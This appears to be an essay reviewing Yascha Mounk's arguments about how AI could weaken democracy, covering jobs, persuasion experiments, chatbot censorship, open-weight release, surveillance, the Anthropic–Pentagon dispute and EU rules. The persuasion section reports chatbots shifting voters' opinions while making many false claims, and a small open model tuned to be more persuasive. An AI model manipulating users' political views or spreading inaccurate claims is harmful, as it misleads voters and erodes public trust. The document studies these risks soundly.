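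Garicano would object that an economy needs customers, since nothing has value if nobody can afford to buy it. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, sets out the opposing view in *AI & Jobs*. On this view, owners of capital can do the consuming, and welfare payments give people no leverage because consumption would stay about the same if the government withheld the payments and left the money untaxed. In the example, the $400 billion that citizens spend with the firms came from taxes on those firms. Giving people shares in computing power would not help either if the government could take the shares away.

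The effect on status is less clear. A payment to everybody carries less shame than unemployment benefits, but it doesn't give anyone a role. Pensioners can live on public money without losing respect, perhaps because others think they have earned it. Few governments dare to cut pensions, which shows how much people can achieve by voting alone. But someone has to make governments respect elections, and the citizens in the example could no longer do that by refusing to work or pay taxes.

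Saudi Arabia has long supported its citizens with oil money while denying them a vote for national office, but Norway, which Mounk doesn't mention in these conversations, was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and still is. Norway is good evidence that an established democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work, but weaker evidence about AI, because it never stopped needing its people. They pay most of the cost of government through ordinary taxes, and the army conscripts both men and women. Researchers also dispute the resource curse itself. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that reliance on oil and minerals had not made them less democratic in the long run.

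Alaska is closer to the example, because it pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Born mentioned it to Mounk as a model that seems to work reasonably well. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a successor who had promised to restore it in full, but their votes did not guarantee the full payment, because the legislature kept paying less than the original formula required.

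### Lost status and backlash

Mounk's second route to a weaker democracy starts with people who expected to become professionals and cannot. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, has a similar theory, though Mounk doesn't cite him in these conversations. Turchin's *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* uses American law graduates as an example. About a quarter of their reported starting salaries cluster around $190,000 and about half around $60,000, with almost none in between. This split developed between 1990 and 2000. Many in the lower group owe $160,000 or more, and Turchin expects most of that group to become "failed elite aspirants".

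The best evidence on how losing work affects people comes from factories. The United States lost about four million manufacturing jobs in the seven years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, partly because of Chinese competition. Autor told Mounk that these were few jobs in a workforce of more than 150 million, but the losses were concentrated in certain places and were associated with more early deaths among men. He doesn't believe money could have made up for the losses, because you cannot repair people's self-esteem "by writing them a check". He said people would much rather have unions and minimum wages that make their jobs pay well. Mounk spoke of a "psychic scar" from no longer feeling necessary. Young graduates may react differently to losing work, since they are more mobile than factory workers. Nobody yet knows which parties they would turn to.

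In *Even Perfect Liberal Governance Could Not Have Stopped Reactionary Populism*, Jonathan Rauch (2026) doubts that economics explains populism at all. His example is Germany, where the far-right Alternative für Deutschland leads national polls even though the country is rich, secure and well governed. He argues that no failure of liberal governments explains why such privileged voters would choose such a party. Rauch is criticizing Acemoglu's book, but his argument also counts against Mounk's older view that stagnant living standards helped populists to win. It counts for less against Mounk's prediction about AI, because populism can grow without an economic shock and still grow faster with one, and because Germans may care about their standing relative to others even when they are well off.

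Engelsberg Ideas' *The wrong prescription for liberal democracy's ills* (2026) blames weak productivity for democracy's troubles. If that were right, AI could strengthen democracy by making economies grow. The invented country above would be a counterexample, since its productivity is high but its citizens have no power over their rulers.

Americans have become uneasy about AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Where the polls gave results by party, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In May, Free Systems had argued that this unease was not yet a backlash, because AI was not among voters' twenty most important issues. It predicted a backlash if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed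 AI.

Some politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, were already speaking out about AI by May, and calls to halt data centre construction were growing louder. But most AI bills in state legislatures dealt with narrower matters such as child safety and schools. Those about work mainly limited how employers could use AI to monitor staff or decide whom to hire and fire. Seeking regulation through ordinary legislatures in this way is how a healthy democracy would respond.

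Large job losses could change that. Free Systems points out that recessions sway far more voters than they put out of work, because people also react to what happens to their neighbours and relatives. If AI made the economy boom at the same time, the essay predicts that people would be furious at being shut out.

### Mounk's remedies

Mounk has said much more about the danger than about how to prevent it. When Born listed ideas such as giving everyone a share in the ownership of AI, guaranteeing jobs and giving workers more say over new technology, Mounk replied that none seemed "particularly convincing". He saw practical and financial problems with all of them, and thought that inventing jobs that AI could do just as well would help only briefly. In his conversation with Acemoglu, he raised shifting taxes away from labour, but only as a question. The public part of his conversation with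 Autor stops at a paywall just before they discuss a world without employment.

Acemoglu proposes developing AI that makes nurses, teachers and electricians more capable, and a tax system that stops favouring machines. He estimates that American employers pay at least 25% in tax when they use labour for a task and less than 5% when they use capital. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* suggests giving citizens direct control over parts of public budgets, and new ways of distributing income if labour markets fail. Only Acemoglu's plan would keep employers and governments dependent on people's work, and that dependence gives people the bargaining power Mounk fears they will lose. Mounk has not adopted the plan. His publisher promises prescriptions that will need "hard choices" and "considerable collective will", but doesn't say what they are.

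## Who controls AI: information, surveillance, companies and states

The loss of bargaining power would probably take decades, because it depends on what happens to jobs. Mounk also fears dangers that could arrive sooner. According to Penguin Random House, he argues in his book that AI is eroding "confidence in a shared truth", stoking cynicism and giving despots new tools for surveillance. In his essays and on his podcast, he has worried that governments and companies will decide what chatbots may say, and that a few firms or countries will control the technology. The evidence for each danger has to be judged separately, and reducing one danger can increase another. For example, if a government has the power to make chatbots accurate, it could use that power to make them obedient.

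### Persuasion and distrust

In December 2025 Mounk told Kelly Born, who directs the Packard Foundation's work on democracy, that he feared "an age of cynicism". He expected fake videos to become so common that people would no longer know which recordings were real, even if they rarely believed the fake ones. Born shared this fear but was less worried about AI changing people's votes, because she thought Americans were too polarised to be easily persuaded.

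Two sets of experiments published that month suggest that she underestimated persuasion. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported on more than 2,300 Americans who each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved people 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports an average shift of ten points in Canada and Poland, where the samples were about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. These shifts don't necessarily change votes, since someone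 who moves from 20 to 23 still prefers the other candidate.

In the larger study, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

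Many of those facts were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions, apparently because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive.

A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only matched debaters who had practised against it. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

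These participants had all agreed to talk to a chatbot as part of a survey, but a real campaign has to find people willing to do so. If one voter in twenty has such a conversation a month before an election, each of them moves by 3 points, and a third of the effect lasts until election day, the average shift across all voters is 0.05 points. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, accordingly judged the chatbots in the two 2025 papers persuasive, "although not extraordinarily" so.

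The 2024 elections support that judgement. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that commentators had overestimated AI's influence on those elections. Voters already receive more political messages than they can take in, so producing more of them cheaply achieves little. In one earlier experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable Americans an average of 754 online advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered results in countries including Britain and France.

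These findings are less reassuring about later elections. Only 7% of people in a 2024 survey cited by Simon and Altay used generative AI for political news. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If the company behind a popular chatbot wanted to favour one side, it could reach its users without any campaign paying for access.

Mounk's own fear is about trust, and evidence about votes doesn't settle it. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral 2024 claim that photographs of a Harris crowd were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there. Dishonest politicians can dismiss real evidence against them in the same way, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". A review of studies covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, cited in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, found that people are good at recognising false news but tend to be too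 sceptical of true news. The mistake that worries Mounk, disbelieving what is true, is therefore the more common one.

He has not shown that AI makes that mistake more common, and Simon and Altay give a reason why it might not. People judge a video largely by who shares it, so a blurred clip from the BBC is more convincing than a polished one from a stranger. But this protects people only while they trust the BBC or a similar outlet. The protection would be weakest in the countries that most concerned Mounk in his earlier work, where populists in government had taken over broadcasters or taught their supporters to distrust them.

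Mounk also told Born that chatbots, which companies train to please their users, might assure both progressives and conservatives that they are right. He acknowledged that the evidence for similar "filter bubbles" on social media was mixed. Lin and colleagues' experiment gives his prediction some support, because chatbots that argued for people's existing preferences strengthened those preferences. However, chatbots had more effect on people who disagreed with them. A company could therefore address the problem by training its chatbot to challenge users, but Mounk objected that someone in Silicon Valley would then be deciding which political values to present as obviously true.

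### Political control over what chatbots say

Mounk had already raised that objection in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI, and especially Google, seemed to have put "a heavy political hand on the scales" during fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which human raters reward the answers they like and penalise the ones they don't. He thought the political mainstream had been too slow to see the harm in letting Silicon Valley, or officials who pressured it, decide what people could say on social media, and he considered political control over AI even worse.

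His argument is liberal and applies whichever side benefits. A social media company that removes a post silences its author. People use chatbots for research and learning, so a company that restricts a chatbot's answers also limits which facts and arguments its users see. Mounk was most opposed to governments and "powerful billionaires" making these decisions together. This is more dangerous than either acting alone, because a company that depends on a government's favour is unlikely to resist its demands, and the government has little reason to restrain a company that helps it.

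Some people online praised the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for being less censored than its American rivals. Mounk tested this by asking DeepSeek and ChatGPT to list taboo topics in American politics and assess whether the taboo claims were true. Both gave conventional answers, which he attributed partly to the views that dominate their training texts. He then asked the same about China. ChatGPT listed several Chinese taboos that it described as false or harmful, while DeepSeek replied that the topic was "beyond my current scope" and suggested talking about something else.

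Mounk tested the chatbots informally over a couple of days and called his impressions preliminary. He doesn't report how many questions he asked or how he worded them, so the test cannot show which chatbot censors more. But even one refusal shows that DeepSeek had its own taboos, which people who asked only about Western controversies would miss. The two chatbots' limits also have different origins. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", whereas no American law required OpenAI to favour particular opinions.

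Mounk doesn't say what a politically fair chatbot would do, which leaves a gap in his position. Every company has to choose which answers to reward, and he told Born that imposing a common view of reality would be as much of a problem as flattering users. Vargiu and Nai suggest making companies disclose what they train their models to do. Companies would still make the choice, but users and journalists could see it, and no official would have to rule on what is true. Disclosure would also help with a subtler form of control that Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study, in which a company could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to them.

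### Why Mounk welcomed open release

A user who dislikes one company's limits can switch to another model if good alternatives exist. DeepSeek became one more alternative when its developer published the model's trained parameters. Mounk called the release "a genuine gift to humanity". Anyone could use the model forever at little or no cost, and developers everywhere could build on it. He compared it with Llama, which Meta had released in the same way.

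Open release is a partial answer to censorship, though Mounk did not present it as one. People who have a model's parameters can run it without the developer's app and train it further. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The Chinese government could not prevent this or withdraw the copies.

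Nobody can withdraw copies from criminals or dictators either. In their 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could do the same without asking any company for access.

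Mounk later accepted the principle behind this objection. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026), he told Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, that no society would want everyone to have technology that makes it easy to cause a pandemic. He said a model should not exist if its developers could not reliably stop it from giving such help, though he thought this situation unlikely. He also imagined 300 companies, each with a chance well below 1% of causing a catastrophe. If each had a 0.1% chance and the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 26%.

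Mounk used that example to argue that the threat of lawsuits would not make companies careful enough, and Ball agreed. The example is also a reason against releasing the most capable models openly, since every additional group that can modify them adds to the risk. Limiting them to a few groups reduces that risk but gives those groups more power. Mounk's praise for DeepSeek is easier to defend for models that cannot do much damage than as a rule for all future models.

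### Surveillance and the Pentagon dispute

The choice between a few powerful owners and many dangerous ones is harder when one owner is a government. Mounk and Ball discussed a case that had just become public. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had supplied the American military since 2024 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025. That autumn a Pentagon official decided the restrictions were too burdensome and tried to renegotiate them.

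According to Ball, Anthropic gave way on some points but not on those two. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Mounk said it would have been normal for the Pentagon to find another supplier, whether or not that was wise. But he found it "really quite extraordinary" for the government to give an American company a label it usually keeps for firms such as China's Huawei.

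Ball explained why a ban on illegal surveillance would not have met Anthropic's concern. The American government normally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can often buy personal data from brokers and analyse it. The relevant laws don't count that analysis as surveillance. Until now the cost of analysts has protected most people, because nobody would pay one to follow an ordinary family. AI agents could do the work of millions of analysts at almost no cost. Mounk concluded that the laws had not changed but were "no longer effective for the purpose" they were meant to serve.

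This is his most convincing argument about surveillance, and it applies even more to dictatorships. In 1989 the East German secret police employed about 90,000 people full time and relied on well over 100,000 informers to watch a population of some 16 million. A government that can replace most of them with software needs the loyalty of fewer people, so surveillance would further reduce citizens' bargaining power. The evidence so far concerns what the technology makes possible, and neither Mounk nor Ball gave an example of a government that had already used AI agents this way.

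Mounk pressed Ball on who should control such technology. He did not want a government to have tools for watching everyone, or private individuals to control systems that might be able to hack into nuclear weapons programmes. He doubted that the question had a good answer. He said that comparing AI with nuclear weapons did not help much, because a president cannot use one to monitor citizens or manipulate public opinion.

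Ball wanted AI to stay in private hands under light regulation, and compared public ownership of it to a government owning every bank and seeing every payment. He also took Anthropic's side in the dispute by signing a brief in its support, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Both positions in the dispute concentrate power. If a company can veto military uses, unelected executives decide what an elected government may do, and citizens are safe only as long as those executives and their competitors keep refusing. The Pentagon's demand sounds more democratic because elected legislators decide what is lawful, but if Mounk is right that surveillance law no longer works as intended, "all lawful purposes" includes some that the legislators meant to prevent.

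Congress could resolve part of this by law. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would take the decision away from both the company and the Pentagon, but it would protect people only if courts were willing to enforce it against the government.

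Courts have so far split over the government's designations of Anthropic. The government relied on two different laws, so the company sued in two places. In March 2026 a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes the judge rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The same court ruled against that designation in August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology.

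Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The ban is limited in practice. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, explained in April, after courts had issued conflicting orders, that military contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. Mounk had predicted that Anthropic would sue and would "quite possibly" win. It has sued but has not yet won.

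The ruling leaves companies free to refuse but makes refusal expensive, and even that freedom may not last. Mounk told Born that many people who expect very rapid progress also expect the government to take over the leading laboratories at some point, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. One institution would then control the models, the surveillance and the army, and no company could refuse.

### Europe's attempt to lead through regulation

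Only countries with leading AI companies face this dilemma directly. Mounk, a citizen of both Germany and the United States, wrote in January 2025 that Europe was "just nowhere" in AI. Its best-known developer, France's Mistral, was far behind, he wrote, money was hard to raise, and the best European engineers had moved to California. He compared Europe's ambition to lead the world in AI regulation to a schoolchild's dream of becoming a hall monitor, and thought it both unrealistic and sad.

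European officials hope that companies will follow EU rules worldwide, which they call the Brussels effect. In Mounk's example, an American carmaker that wants to sell in Europe has to meet European fuel standards, and may find it cheaper to build all its cars that way. He told Ball that the effect would not work for the main dangers of AI, because the EU's AI Act would not stop engineered pandemics, autonomous drones, mass job losses or uncontrollable AI at the European border.

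The Act's record supports him in part. It has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the accompanying code of practice, while Meta refused. The companies evidently wanted to stay in the European market. Born made a similar point about the EU's data protection law, saying that Google's European profits had roughly doubled since it was introduced. But signing the code doesn't show that it changed how the companies build their models. Ball said that a Californian law with some of the same requirements mostly turned existing practice into law.

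The rules for organisations that use AI have fared worse. Ball explained that the EU wrote most of the Act before ChatGPT, with single-purpose systems in mind, such as a program that recommends whether to grant a loan. An insurer may use one language model for ten thousand tasks, and it is hard to say which count as decisions about a customer. Mounk told Ball he understood that the EU had already suspended some of the rules. The *National Law Review* reports that the delay became law only on 27 July 2026, and that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

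This delay fits a weaker version of Mounk's claim, that fear of falling further behind makes a government less willing to enforce strict rules. Ball, too, thought Europe had "really backed down". But the delay doesn't prove that a region without leading AI companies cannot regulate them, because it mainly affects European banks, hospitals and employers.

Mounk's criticism is weakest on surveillance, where Europe doesn't need to influence California. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by the police, and European courts can enforce those rules against European governments. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, which were the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A European army that wants the most capable models has to accept the terms of an American company, which the American government can pressure.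 Europe's other choices are Mistral or an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one.
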